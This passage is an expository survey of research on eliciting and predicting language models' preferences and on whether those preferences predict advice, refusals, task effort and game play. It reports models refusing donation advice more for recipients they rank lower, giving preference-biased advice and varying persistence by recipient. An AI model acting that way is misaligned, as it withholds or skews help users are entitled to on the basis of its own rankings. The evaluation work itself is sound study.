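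A forecaster who knows an agent's utility function can set a minimum on how well the agent will do by its own standard. If the forecaster can list ten options that the agent knows about, and the best is worth 100 to it, the agent will choose something worth at least 100. But the forecaster still can't tell what the agent will do if it finds an eleventh option. More capable agents will usually find more options that aren't on the list, so their actions can become harder to predict even if their preferences are known exactly. The new options may also lead to outcomes that the forecaster never tested, like Ben's kickback.

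The same problem can distort the preferences that the observer infers. One of Shah and colleagues' simulated agents plans only a few steps ahead, so it goes to a small reward nearby instead of a larger one beyond its planning range. An observer who assumes it considered both would conclude it prefers the smaller reward. If the agent's designers later let it plan further ahead, it would go to the larger reward, and the observer's forecast would be wrong even though the agent's preferences hadn't changed. Skalse and Abate cite earlier work showing that a wrong assumption about which options the agent had can sometimes lead to catastrophic errors in the inferred reward.

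### Fitting a language model's costs from its diagnoses

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, address the problem of unknown beliefs by asking models to state them. They tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and two versions of GPT-5, one set to reason at length and the other minimally. The cases concerned heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. For each patient, they asked a model for the probability that the patient had the condition. Separately, they gave it the same evidence and asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out, or defer the decision.

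They then looked for the three costs that best explained the decisions, those of a false positive (diagnosing a healthy patient), a false negative (missing the condition) and deferring. Suppose a false positive costs 1, a false negative 4 and deferring 0.5. The table gives the expected cost of each decision when the model's estimated probability of the condition is p.

| Decision | Expected cost | p = 10% | p = 30% | p = 60% |
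|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose the condition | (1 − p) × 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Rule it out | p × 4 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Defer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A model with these costs would rule the condition out at 10%, defer at 30% and diagnose it at 60%. Real models are less consistent, so Yamin and colleagues used the logit formula to find the costs that made the observed decisions most likely. This gives only the ratios between the costs, because multiplying them all by ten and making the choices ten times noisier would produce the same decisions.

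The least costly decision, calculated from the fitted costs and the reported probabilities, matched the model's actual decision in 61% to 82% of cases, depending on the model. When Yamin and colleagues instead used costs that the models stated themselves, the decisions matched in only 24% to 60% of cases. The models' descriptions of their own priorities were therefore a poor guide to their decisions.

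The fitted costs had an advantage because the researchers scored them on the same decisions they had used to fit them. There were only three numbers to fit, so this probably doesn't explain most of the gap. The models also deferred almost every time in some settings, so always predicting "defer" would have matched most of those decisions without any information about the patient.

The researchers then tested whether the fitted costs could predict the effect of a new prompt. In one experiment, the prompt told the model which costs to use. To forecast the benefit, they calculated the least costly decisions under both the old fitted costs and the new ones, without changing the model's reported probabilities. They compared both sets of decisions with the patients' true conditions to see how much the total cost would fall. In the other experiment, the prompt included an accurate probability for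 each patient, so they kept the fitted costs and replaced the probabilities. The table shows how closely the predicted improvements correlated with the real ones.

| What the prompt added | Forecast made without the new decisions | Calculation using costs fitted to the new decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Costs to use | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Accurate probabilities | −0.26 | 0.75 |

Only the middle column contains forecasts. The figures on the right use costs that the researchers estimated from the new decisions themselves, so they show how well the model of beliefs and costs can describe those decisions afterwards. For the prompts that specified costs, the forecast was useful but imprecise, mainly because the AI models didn't fully adopt the costs they were given. Their fitted costs usually moved in the right direction, but some stopped short of the target, others overshot, and a minority moved the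 wrong way.

The forecast of how much accurate probabilities would help failed. Larger predicted improvements tended to go with slightly smaller real ones. Yamin and colleagues found that supplying a probability changed the models' fitted costs as well as their beliefs. The models acted as if deferring had become more costly relative to a wrong diagnosis, so they gave a definite diagnosis more often.

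They also put each model's own probability estimate, taken from a separate conversation, into the prompt. This should have made no difference to a model that was already acting on that estimate, but it changed the fitted costs substantially. The models may not have been using those probabilities in their original decisions, in which case the original fitted costs were partly making up for wrong beliefs, as with the doctor who overestimates. Or the models may treat a decision with a stated probability as a different kind of decision from one without it. The fitted costs can't show which explanation is right.

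Yamin and colleagues checked whether errors in the reported probabilities could have distorted the results. Adding random errors that shifted the probabilities by about 10% changed the typical cost ratio by at most 2.5%, and averaging five reports for each patient changed it by less than 2%. These checks cover random errors, but not a model that consistently reports a probability different from the one it acts on. Such a systematic error changed the doctor's cost ratio from 4 to 1.5. The reported probabilities also depended somewhat on the prompt. They moved by 0.09 to 0.11 when the researchers repeated the same prompt, and by 0.11 to 0.22 when the prompt also specified costs.

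## Eliciting a language model's choices and predicting the rest

Yamin and colleagues estimated only three costs for each model. Other researchers estimate a utility for each of several hundred outcomes, then check the estimates by predicting answers they left out of the fitting.

### From answers to utilities

The procedure in *Utility Engineering* has five steps:

1. Write a list of outcomes, each a short sentence. Mazeika and colleagues used about 500, ranging from the gift of a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty and a devastating asteroid impact.
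2. Show the language model two outcomes, labeled A and B, and ask which it would prefer. Tell it to reply with one letter and nothing else.
3. Ask again with the outcomes in the opposite order, and repeat both versions. Mazeika and colleagues asked each version ten times, which gives 20 answers per pair.
4. Find the utilities that best match the share of answers each outcome won.
5. Use the utilities to predict the answers for pairs kept out of step 4. The share of correct predictions is the *held-out accuracy*.

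Step 4 uses a *Thurstonian* model, which takes its name from the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It assumes that the value of outcome i varies from one occasion to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ_i and variance σ_i², and that the agent picks whichever outcome has the higher value at the time. The probability of choosing i over j is then

Φ((μ_i − μ_j) / √(σ_i² + σ_j²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the means are 1.2 and 0.4 and both variances are 0.5, the expression inside Φ is 0.8/1, and the agent chooses i about 79% of the time. With variances of 2, the same means would give only 66%.

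If a third outcome has a mean of −0.4 and a variance of 0.5, the agent should choose i over it about 95% of the time, even if nobody has asked about that pair. The logit model allows the same kind of inference, but in its usual form every option is equally noisy, whereas here each outcome has its own variance.

The agent chooses i over j more than half the time only if i has the higher mean, whatever the variances. The fitted majority choices therefore always follow a single ordering, even if the language model's actual majority choices form cycles.

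Mazeika and colleagues asked about only some of the possible pairs of outcomes. They started with a random set in which each outcome appeared equally often, fitted the utilities, and then concentrated on pairs whose fitted mean utilities were close and whose outcomes had come up least. For the same number of questions, this method gave better predictions than picking pairs at random.

### Accuracy on held-out pairs

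Mazeika and colleagues fitted one utility per outcome to the answers of 23 language models. The utilities predicted held-out answers more accurately for models that scored higher on a standard test of general knowledge, and they fit the largest models' answers best.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the exercise on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, to prepare for an experiment on incentives. They used four lists of outcomes. Three were about saving the lives of some number of people of a given religion, animals of a given species, or people from a given country, and the fourth consisted of policy proposals. They held out a random 5% of the pairs in each list and fitted utilities to a selection of the rest. These utilities predicted the held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 94.4%.

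| List | Number of outcomes | Mean accuracy | Range across the seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religions | 168 | 98.6% | 97.6% to 100% |
| Animals | 156 | 93.7% | 91.6% to 95.9% |
| Countries | 150 | 93.4% | 89.1% to 95.2% |
| Policies | 136 | 92.1% | 88.9% to 95.8% |

These models are clearly not answering at random, since a model that did would score about 50%. But the forecasts were fairly easy. A typical fit used about 9,100 questions, or 4,550 pairs if each was asked once in each order. On a list of 150 outcomes, that is around two-fifths of all the pairs, and each outcome would have appeared in about 60 of them. Both outcomes in a held-out pair had almost certainly been compared with dozens of others. Those comparisons showed roughly where each one ranked, so forecasting the choice only required working out which was higher. This is interpolation, the "new combination" case from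 the first section.

If the answers contain no errors, 945 questions are enough to sort 150 outcomes. The fits also used several times that many, although the forecaster needed some of the extra questions to cope with noise.

The lists of lives saved also give forecasters a shortcut, the number of people saved. In the religion list, the three highest-ranked outcomes for every model each saved 1,000 people, and the three lowest each saved one. Within a single religion, species or country, the fitted utilities followed the number saved almost perfectly, with an average rank correlation of 0.9998. This confirms that the answers make sense, but a forecaster could have guessed without questioning a model that it would rather save 1,000 people than one. Of the four lists, predictions were least accurate for the policy list, which has no such numbers. Even there, most of the models put a total national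 ban on abortion among their three least favored policies, so knowing one model's answers would help predict another's.

When economists test for GARP, they compare people with random choosers. A similar benchmark would help here, such as the accuracy of a forecaster who knows the list of outcomes and how other models answered, but has never questioned this one. If that forecaster scored 85%, an accuracy of 94% would mean that using the model's own answers had removed 60% of the forecaster's errors. That is respectable, but less striking than 94% compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

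Held-out accuracy also doesn't measure how strongly a model prefers one outcome to another. A prediction counts as correct if the model chose the predicted outcome more often, so the score depends only on the order of the fitted means. Forecasts of 51% and 99% count the same. Predicting how a model would choose between gambles also requires the sizes of the gaps between the means, which this score doesn't test.

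### Holding out whole outcomes

A harder test would leave some outcomes out of the fitting altogether. The Thurstonian model can't predict choices involving such an outcome, because it estimates each outcome's mean separately and would have no data for this one. The forecaster has to add an assumption, as with the shop that starts to sell coffee.

For outcomes that consist of a quantity of something, *Utility Engineering* supplies one. Its researchers fitted the curve

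U(N) = a ln(N) + b

to the utilities of N units of each good, with separate values of a and b for each good. If saving ten people has a utility of 0.2 and saving 1,000 has a utility of 1.4, the curve puts saving 100 people at 0.8, since each tenfold increase adds the same amount. The curve often fitted very closely, though the researchers dropped goods for which it didn't. It can fill in a missing quantity of a familiar good, but it can't value an unfamiliar good, for which both a and b are unknown.

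Mazeika and colleagues also trained *linear probes*, simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a language model's internal activity as it processes text, to estimate the mean and variance of an outcome's utility. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the separately fitted utilities did. A probe can assign a utility to a sentence that never appeared in any question, which makes it a natural tool for predicting choices about new outcomes. But the researchers trained the probes on the same preference data as before and judged them by how well they explained choices between pairs, so the results are weaker evidence about outcomes outside the list.

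Predicting across subjects may be harder still. Zhou and Ackerman fitted each of their lists separately, so their utilities don't show how a model would weigh a policy against a number of lives. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) used surveys of cultural values and found that a model's agreement with a culture on some issues was a poor guide to its agreement on held-out issues. They measured similarity to groups of people, not the accuracy of a utility function, so their results don't conflict with Zhou and Ackerman's. Together, the results suggest that 94% accuracy within one list shouldn't be assumed for another.

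A forecaster might instead try to predict a new model's choices from those of related models. *Utility Engineering* gives this some support, because it found that larger models had more similar utilities than smaller ones. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, found much less agreement. They asked nine models to state the probability that a described traveler would fly to each of 300 American airports, and ran similar tests with restaurants and products. A model's most likely choices usually settled after a few repetitions. But Llama models of different sizes, from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, named the same five most likely airports in fewer than 13% of cases, and changing the model's size altered the answers more than changing the prompt did. Matching five airports out of 300 is a strict requirement. Agreement is easier on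 the list in *Utility Engineering*, which includes both asteroid impacts and free kayaks, because models can easily rank the extremes alike and still differ on everything in between.

### Cycles and gambles

Mazeika and colleagues tested transitivity by drawing sets of three outcomes at random and calculating the probability that the model's answers formed a cycle. This probability was below 1% for the largest models, compared with 25% for a chooser indifferent between all the outcomes and about 5.6% for the attribute-counting agent in the section on cycles. A random sample could still miss cycles confined to a small group of similar outcomes, like Tversky's gambles.

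They also tested whether the models' preferences over gambles fit expected utility. They asked the models about gambles, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, alongside ordinary outcomes, and fitted a utility to each gamble as they did to each outcome. If $100 has a utility of 0.9 and nothing has a utility of −0.5, the gamble should have a utility of 0.2. The average difference between the fitted utility and this prediction was smaller in more capable models.

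This is a demanding test because expected utility theory derives gaps in utility from choices between gambles, while the Thurstonian model derives them from how consistently an agent picks one outcome over another. Someone might choose $10 over $9 every time and still care very little about the extra dollar. The Thurstonian model would put the two amounts far apart, and a forecaster who used those utilities to predict choices between gambles would be wrong. The two kinds of gap roughly agree in the larger language models, although the axioms don't require it.

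The researchers then tried gambles whose probabilities the model had to supply. For instance, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election should equal the average utility of the individual candidates winning, weighted by how likely the model thinks each is to win. The error again shrank as models became more capable, with a correlation of about −0.68 between the error and the general-knowledge score. To use this result, a forecaster needs to know the model's probabilities as well as its utilities, so the problem of unknown beliefs applies here too.

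In a third test, they described 20 short processes in which a starting situation leads to a good or a bad ending. For example, the good ending might have a 70% chance from one start and a 20% chance from another. In larger models, the utilities of the starting situations more closely matched what the endings' utilities and probabilities implied. The match was poor when the researchers substituted implausible probabilities, so that working hard made promotion less likely, which shows that the method doesn't produce a good fit for just any probabilities.

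Andrews cites less favorable evidence from Tak and colleagues (2026), who tested whether language models' choices satisfy the axioms of completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. They found widespread violations, though fewer in models that reasoned longer before answering. The two findings may be compatible, because the average error can be small even when many individual choices break an axiom, especially if the model values the options involved about equally. Small errors of that kind matter little for most forecasts but a great deal when predicting a choice between two options of similar value.

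### The order of the options

When two outcomes are closely matched, many models pick the same letter whichever outcome it stands for. In the uncertain pairs that *Utility Engineering* examined, GPT-4o tended to answer A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favored B. A skeptic could conclude that the models have no preference to measure and that the fitting procedure creates one from noise.

Mazeika and colleagues reply that always answering A is how a model expresses indifference when the question doesn't allow a tie. If it answers A in both orders, each outcome wins half the time, and averaging correctly records a 50–50 split. As evidence, they show that across a wide range of models, utilities fitted to the averaged answers predict held-out choices much better than utilities fitted without averaging. They also note that the effect is rarer in larger models.

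Averaging does help, but it would also help if the habit were an ordinary bias unrelated to indifference. Suppose a model follows the logit formula, with a utility gap of 0.5 in favor of outcome x and a bias of 2, on the same scale, toward whichever outcome appears as option A. It chooses x about 92% of the time when x comes first and 18% of the time when x comes second. The average is 55%, compared with 62% for the same model without the bias, so averaging recovers the direction of the preference but understates its strength. If the researcher sets the *temperature*, which controls how random the model's answers are, to zero, as Zhou and Ackerman did, the same model chooses option A in both orders, and its preference for x disappears from the data.

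To predict the model's choices, accounting for its habit of favoring A matters more than explaining it. Held-out accuracy is usually measured on answers averaged over both orders, but a user who asks once uses only one order. On a close pair, the model in the example will pick x either nearly always or rarely, depending on the order in which the user typed the options. The averaged forecast of 55% would be off by 37 percentage points in either case.

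In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) measured such effects in twelve models, using choices between investments described by expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. One question offered a 5% return with a 10% standard deviation, or a 12% return with a 20% standard deviation. The model had to answer with one *token*, the unit of text it produces at each step.

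This restriction lets a researcher measure a preference without repeated sampling. Before producing a token, a model gives every possible token a score, called a *logit*, and converts the scores to probabilities. Buchanan and Foster point out that this conversion is the logit model of random utility, with the scores as utilities and the temperature as the amount of noise. For models whose internal calculations they could inspect, they could subtract the score for B from the score for A after a single run. For the others, they estimated the difference from repeated answers, as an economist would with people.

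The models did well on the economic content of the choices. They rejected investments that were worse in both return and risk, their preferences changed gradually as returns and risks changed, and their rankings were close to perfectly transitive. All twelve were risk averse, to degrees that differed between developers. They did worst on two tests of features that should not matter. Moving an investment to a different position in the list could change its value to the model, and adding a third investment that was strictly worse than one of the original two could change how strongly the model preferred one of those two over the other.

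The second result violates the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, a property of the logit model under which the odds between two options don't depend on what else is on offer. (This differs from the independence of mixed gambles.) Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model's ordering is fairly stable but the strength of its preferences is not, and that this instability is visible mainly near indifference. Suppose adding a useless third option multiplies the odds of choosing A over B by 0.6. If the model chose A 95% of the time before, it now does so about 92% of the time, and the forecast of its majority choice stays the same. If it chose A 60% of the time, A's share falls to about 47% and the majority choice switches to B.

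### Forced choices and changes of wording

When a model must answer A or B, its answers will show a preference or indifference even if it has neither. Zhou and Ackerman counted each unusable reply as half a vote for each outcome, so a model that declines to rank people by religion looks the same in their data as one that is indifferent between the options. The completeness of the measured preferences is therefore partly a product of the method.

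This matters most for exchange rates. *Utility Engineering* used its logarithmic curves to calculate how many lives of one kind a model would trade for another, and reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. On a logarithmic curve, a modest preference can produce a ratio that large. Suppose multiplying the number of lives by ten raises utility by 0.5 and all variances are 0.5. A model that chooses one country over another 69% of the time when the numbers are equal then has an implied exchange rate of ten to one. The less a model's utility rises with the number of lives, the larger the ratio that the same preference produces.

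Mazeika and colleagues observe that the same model may answer no when asked outright whether it has such preferences, and they treat the elicited choices as the better evidence. A critic could say that the choices instead reflect a format in which the model can't answer "equal". An evaluator can investigate this by offering a tie as a third answer and by asking directly about ten lives against one. If the exchange rate is right, the model should be nearly indifferent when the numbers match it, however it answers the direct question about countries.

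Khan and colleagues, whose work on cultural values is discussed above, also found that models' answers depended heavily on how researchers presented the questions, so minor differences in method could change an evaluation's results. The checks in *Utility Engineering* are more reassuring. Mazeika and colleagues repeated the elicitation with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in seven languages, with typing errors and altered punctuation, reworded questions, different option labels, and after long passages of unrelated software code. The fitted utilities correlated highly across the versions. Changing the temperature made almost no difference, with correlations above 0.99, although GPT-4o's utilities were more sensitive to the number of answers collected.

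These correlations are calculated over a whole list of outcomes, from an asteroid impact to a gift of $500,000, so they will be high if a model keeps the extremes in place. Two neighboring outcomes could swap places in every version with little effect on the correlation. The checks show that rewording leaves the broad ranking intact, which is enough to predict most choices between randomly chosen pairs, but not that a particular close comparison would stay the same. Published claims about a model's values often depend on such close comparisons.

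### Budget tests and personas

Researchers have also given language models the tests that economists designed for shoppers. The best-known result is from 2023 and concerns an older model, GPT-3.5. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* reported the model's budget choices in four areas: risk, the timing of payments, sharing money with others, and food. According to Andrews, the model's efficiency index averaged more than 0.997 in every area, higher than that of people in comparable experiments.

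Each question involved only two goods, and there were relatively few budgets. Andrews accepts that the tests were powerful enough for their purpose, but expects that settings with more goods and budgets would expose more violations. Such settings are easy to run on a model. A test with two goods also never checks the longer chains that GARP rules out. Even a model that always spends half its money on each good has an index of exactly 1, because its purchases fit a Cobb-Douglas utility function. Its choices would be easy to predict, but the score would be little evidence of whether it weighs the goods against each other.

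The efficiency index can also miss a violation that depends on an exact tie in cost, as in the borderline record in the section on cycles. Andrews proves that an evaluator can avoid this by drawing prices at random from a continuous range, provided the model always spends its whole budget and treats each question separately. Exact ties then have probability zero, so with probability one the index equals 1 only when the choices satisfy GARP.

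Later work shows that the scores depend on the role a model is playing. Andrews reports a 2025 finding by Wen that giving a model a persona, such as an economist or a biotechnology expert, substantially reduced its compliance with GARP. He suggests fixing one role for each batch of questions, since there is no reason to expect choices made in different roles to agree. This avoids contradictions between roles but doesn't explain why a persona would make a model less consistent within a single role. An evaluator who has tested a model without a persona also can't assume that the result holds when the model is given one.

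Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, examined personas in a more practical setting. They told each model that it was making decisions for a user and had it choose between two rooms at a Hong Kong hotel, which differed in view, floor, price, cancellation terms and extras such as club lounge access. Each model made 240 such choices, and the researchers fitted a logit model to them to estimate the language model's *willingness to pay* for each feature. For example, if a harbor view adds 0.6 to a room's utility and every extra HK$100 subtracts 0.15, the language model is willing to pay HK$400 for the view.

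The larger models gave interpretable figures, which were generally higher than those of real hotel guests in an earlier study. As expected, the figures rose when the prompt described a business traveler whose company was paying or listed expensive rooms the user had chosen before, and fell for a student on a tight budget or a user who had picked cheap rooms.

An assistant that chooses cheaper rooms for a student is doing its job, so this sensitivity to the user's description isn't inconsistent. But it means the fitted figures describe a model together with a prompt. A forecaster therefore has to treat the user's description as part of each option, much as the observer had to distinguish soup in winter from soup in summer. The forecaster also has to collect answers under the descriptions that will come up in use.

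Reusens and colleagues also tried four smaller language models but left them out of the analysis. These models often picked the first room whatever its features, the logit model explained little of their behavior, and some of the estimates implied that they preferred to pay more. Dropping them was reasonable for a study of willingness to pay, since their figures would have been meaningless. But the published estimates therefore cover only language models whose choices the logit model could describe. An evaluator testing an unfamiliar model would need to check whether it habitually picks the first option before trusting any utilities fitted to its answers.

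## Whether elicited preferences predict other behavior

The utilities in the last section predicted a language model's answers to questions much like the ones used to fit them. Evaluators usually want to predict other behavior, such as what advice the model will give, which requests it will refuse or how well it will do a job. *Transfer* is how well a preference measured in one setting predicts a different kind of behavior. Several research groups tested it in 2026 and mostly found that preferences predict new behavior when it closely resembles the original questions, but that the predictions become unreliable as the behavior becomes less similar.

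### Advice, refusals and test scores

*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The experiments covered five models from two unnamed companies and 72 possible recipients of donations.

They measured each model's preferences in two ways. They asked which recipient it preferred in each of the 2,556 pairs, five times per pair, and converted the answers into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. They also asked it to rank 36 of the recipients in a single answer. The two orderings agreed closely in every model, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.92. As a control, they asked the models to put the same recipients in alphabetical order. The models did this almost perfectly, and the alphabetical order was unrelated to the preference order.

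They then tested several kinds of behavior in separate queries, so that no model could see its earlier answers. The table shows how this behavior correlated with the models' preferences.

| Behavior | Rank correlation with the model's preferences |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two recipients to donate to | 0.94 to 0.98 in all five models |
| Advising a user how to divide $100,000 | 0.80 to 0.91 in all five |
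| Refusing to give donation advice about less-preferred recipients | 0.57 to 0.83 in all five |
| Accuracy on reading questions that win money for a recipient | 0.55 and 0.64 in two models, −0.24 in one, no clear relationship in two |
| Refusing to answer those questions for less-preferred recipients | 0.69 in one model, −0.54 in another, no clear relationship in a third; two never refused |

The rankings predicted the model's advice very accurately, but "which do you prefer?" and "which should I donate to?" are nearly the same question. A model that considered one charity more effective than another would favor it in both answers, whether or not it cared what happened to the charity. The prompt also told the model that the user understood the decision was subjective, which Slama and colleagues acknowledge may have given it permission to use its own preferences. Still, users do ask for advice,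 and an evaluator who only wanted to predict that advice could do so from the rankings.

The researchers measured refusals by repeating each request until the model gave a usable answer, up to 100 times, and counting the attempts. Models needed more attempts when they liked either recipient less, and the increase was larger than expected when they disliked both. When three of the models refused to advise on a donation, they called it a personal decision 96–99% of the time for their most-preferred recipients and 51–61% of the time for their least-preferred.

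The reading questions came from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The prompt described a competition in which each correct answer would let the user donate prize money to a named recipient. In the model with the strongest relationship between preference and accuracy, accuracy rose from 88.9% for its least-preferred recipients to 89.5% for its most-preferred ones, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. The correlation of 0.64 was high only because averaging over thousands of questions makes very small differences visible. For any single question, the best forecast is that this model will answer correctly, regardless of the recipient.

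Another model was slightly less accurate for the recipients it preferred. This result narrowly missed the preregistered threshold but passed it on a second set of 3,270 questions. A forecaster who knew only the two models' rankings could not have predicted which would do better for its favorites and which worse.

The researchers also tested models on longer tasks that required using tools over several steps. They used 53 research questions from the GAIA benchmark and 16 hacking challenges from the Cybench benchmark. Success again meant a donation, to one of the model's five most-preferred or five least-preferred recipients. No model's performance differed significantly between the two groups. But the hacking challenges gave only 400 runs per group, so if about half the runs succeeded, a gap of up to about seven percentage points could easily be chance. Slama and colleagues warn that the test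 lacked the power to find small effects, and it could not have detected one as small as the effect on the reading questions.

Slama and colleagues suggest two explanations for the weak effects on performance. Developers train models intensively to be helpful, and this may outweigh any preference about who benefits. Or the preferences may be shallow associations that a model picked up from text, which are enough to produce a consistent ranking but not to change how it does a task. If helpfulness training explains the result, preferences might have more effect where that training is weaker or the instructions are ambiguous. The researchers propose testing this on models with different amounts of helpfulness training.

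### Promising a model an outcome it prefers

Zhou and Ackerman, whose fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, then used those utilities as incentives. They had seven models write persuasive essays, grant proposal abstracts and technical incident reports, and translate Chinese texts into English. The prompt described a competition and said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won.

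Each model did each piece of work twice, with prompts that differed only in the promised outcome. One outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking and the other from the bottom third. Three other language models then judged which version was better without seeing the promised outcomes. They saw each pair in both orders, and the majority decided. The researchers left out ties. This produced 8,400 comparisons across 28 combinations of model and task.

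A failure to find any difference would mean little if the judges couldn't recognize better work, so Zhou and Ackerman changed the prompts in other ways and used the same judges.

| Difference between the two prompts | Version counted | Share of wins | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promised outcome ranked high or low by the model | High-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7% to 53.6% |
| A plea to try hard, or none | Plea | 76.8% | 71.8% to 81.8% |
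| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | "World-class" | 61.2% | 57.1% to 65.7% |
| Sponsor funds a harmful cause, or no sponsor | Harmful cause | 40.5% | 35.7% to 45.3% |

The plea produced clearly better work in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the judges could detect better work. The high-ranked outcome produced clearly better work in none. The plea also made the incident reports about 66 words longer, while a high-ranked outcome added about two words. Even at the upper end of the interval, a preferred outcome would win only about 54 comparisons in 100.

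Unattractive outcomes don't seem to explain why the models did no better work for outcomes they preferred. The win rate didn't rise with the gap between the two outcomes' utilities, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a competition with no stated outcome. Lack of time to think about the stakes doesn't seem to explain it either, since the essay results were the same when the models could reason before writing. The models were also capable of better work, because the plea easily beat the baseline prompt, while the high-ranked outcomes won only 48.6% of comparisons against it.

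These checks leave two explanations open. One is that the models didn't believe the promise, since essay competitions don't usually save 1,000 lives. In the comments on *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the study, a reader noted that it is hard to put lives at stake realistically in an essay task. Someone replied that researchers also have to avoid hinting at what they want, because the models will pick up on it.

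The results for harmful causes show that the models don't ignore what the sponsor will fund. But developers train models not to assist with harm, so a model might write worse whenever a prompt mentions a harmful cause, even if it doesn't believe that anyone will fund it. Researchers could test this by asking each model, in a separate conversation, how likely the promised outcome is if the model wins. If preferred outcomes improved the work only when the model thought them likely, disbelief would explain at least part of the result.

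The other explanation is that models don't treat the quality of their writing as a way to get what they prefer. A model may have learned to write to a certain standard unless its instructions ask for more. Its preferences could still affect decisions that the instructions leave open, such as how long to keep trying. *Value Leakage* (2026) gives some evidence of this. When success at a multi-step task led to a donation, the number of attempts models made depended on who would receive the money. A 300-turn limit cut off 12.5% of the runs with Gemini 3.1 Pro, mostly where it was most persistent, so its averages understate how long it would have continued.

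To show that elicited preferences predict how long models persist, an evaluator would have to find that models persist longer for the recipients they had ranked higher in a separate test. Finding only that persistence varies with the recipient doesn't show this.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences elicited this way are not desires that motivate a model as similar preferences would motivate an animal, so misaligned ones are not necessarily a safety concern. Their evidence supports this for writing quality in the seven models they tested, which excluded the latest frontier models because of cost. It doesn't cover advice or refusals, where Slama and colleagues found strong effects. A model that ranks some nationalities above others might write equally good essays for all of them and still give biased advice.

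### From economic instruments to games

In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) tested whether standard economic tasks predict how language models behave when the results of their decisions depend on what others do. They gave 15 of these tasks to Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. In some, the model divided money between itself and someone else. In others, it chose between money and an environmental benefit.

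The same models then played three games of one to five rounds against a scripted partner. The prompt included the partner's rule. In each round, both players received ten tokens and chose a number from 0 to 10.

- In the *public goods game*, a contributed token returns less than one token to the contributor but more than one to the two players combined.
- In the *collective-risk dilemma*, both players risk losing part of what they kept if their joint contribution is below a threshold.
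- In the *common-pool resource dilemma*, both players draw on a shared stock, which pays less per unit the more they draw and collapses if they draw too much.

Every choice could also affect the environment, which the game scored separately from money. Abels and colleagues fitted one utility function to all the settings, with weights for money, inequality between the players and the environment. The altruism parameter is the share of the weight on money that goes to the partner's earnings, so a player at 0 cares only about its own earnings and a player at 0.5 cares equally about both. They estimated these parameters jointly with noise, short-sighted planning and a habit of repeating earlier choices, so that careless choices wouldn't be mistaken for selfish ones.

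When the prompt gave the models no priorities, all three showed altruism of about 0.5 on the instruments but close to 0 in every game. The instruments also implied a strong concern for the environment, but its weight was much lower in the games and almost zero in the common-pool game. The weight on inequality was near zero throughout.

The two estimates of altruism can imply opposite forecasts. Suppose a token contributed to the public good returns 0.6 to the player and gives 0.8 to the partner, so the player loses 0.4 by contributing it. If we ignore the environment, a player with an altruism of 0.5 values the contribution at −0.4 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2 and should contribute all ten tokens, while a player with an altruism of 0 should contribute none.

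Abels and colleagues tested the instruments' forecasts on the last round of each game, when no future rounds remain to plan for. In all nine combinations of model and game, the models earned more for themselves than forecast. The difference was largest in the public goods game, where the forecast was a fairly even split but Muse and Qwen kept their own earnings high and left their partner with little.

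Forecasting from one game to another worked better. For this test, the researchers gave the models written personas, such as one that cared only about its own money or one that cared equally about money and the environment. The fitted weights broadly followed these instructions, with correlations to the intended weights of 0.92 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.89 in the public goods game, 0.87 in the common-pool dilemma and 0.83 on the instruments. But the estimates in a single setting could be far off. A persona told to care only about the environment should have an environmental weight of 1, but the average estimate was 0.985 in the collective-risk dilemma and only 0.423 in the common-pool dilemma.

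The researchers then used the numbers fitted in one game, without adjustment, to predict choices in another. They compared these forecasts with a benchmark that used the persona's intended priorities and assumed almost perfect play. In most comparisons, including every transfer into the collective-risk dilemma, the forecasts picked the model's actual choice at least as often as the benchmark did. They did modestly worse than the benchmark for Qwen when predicting the common-pool dilemma, and for Muse when predicting the public goods game from the common-pool dilemma.

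They also assigned better probabilities to the choices, but that comparison overstates their advantage, because a benchmark that assumes almost perfect play gives almost no probability to a mistake and scores very badly whenever one occurs. The results were mixed when the researchers compared the predicted and actual balance of money, inequality and environmental effects. Every transfer from the collective-risk dilemma beat the benchmark, but every transfer from the common-pool dilemma to the public goods game did worse than it.

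The three games have much more in common with one another than with the instruments, including the ten tokens, the scripted partner and the repeated rounds. The persona's instructions were also in the prompt in both games, so similar behavior may show that the model was following the same instructions rather than a preference of its own. Abels and colleagues used a single wording for each persona and each game, so nobody knows how much the results depend on phrasing. Their result is most useful to an evaluator who has watched an agent with given instructions in one setting and wants to predict its behavior in a similar one.

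### Questionnaires

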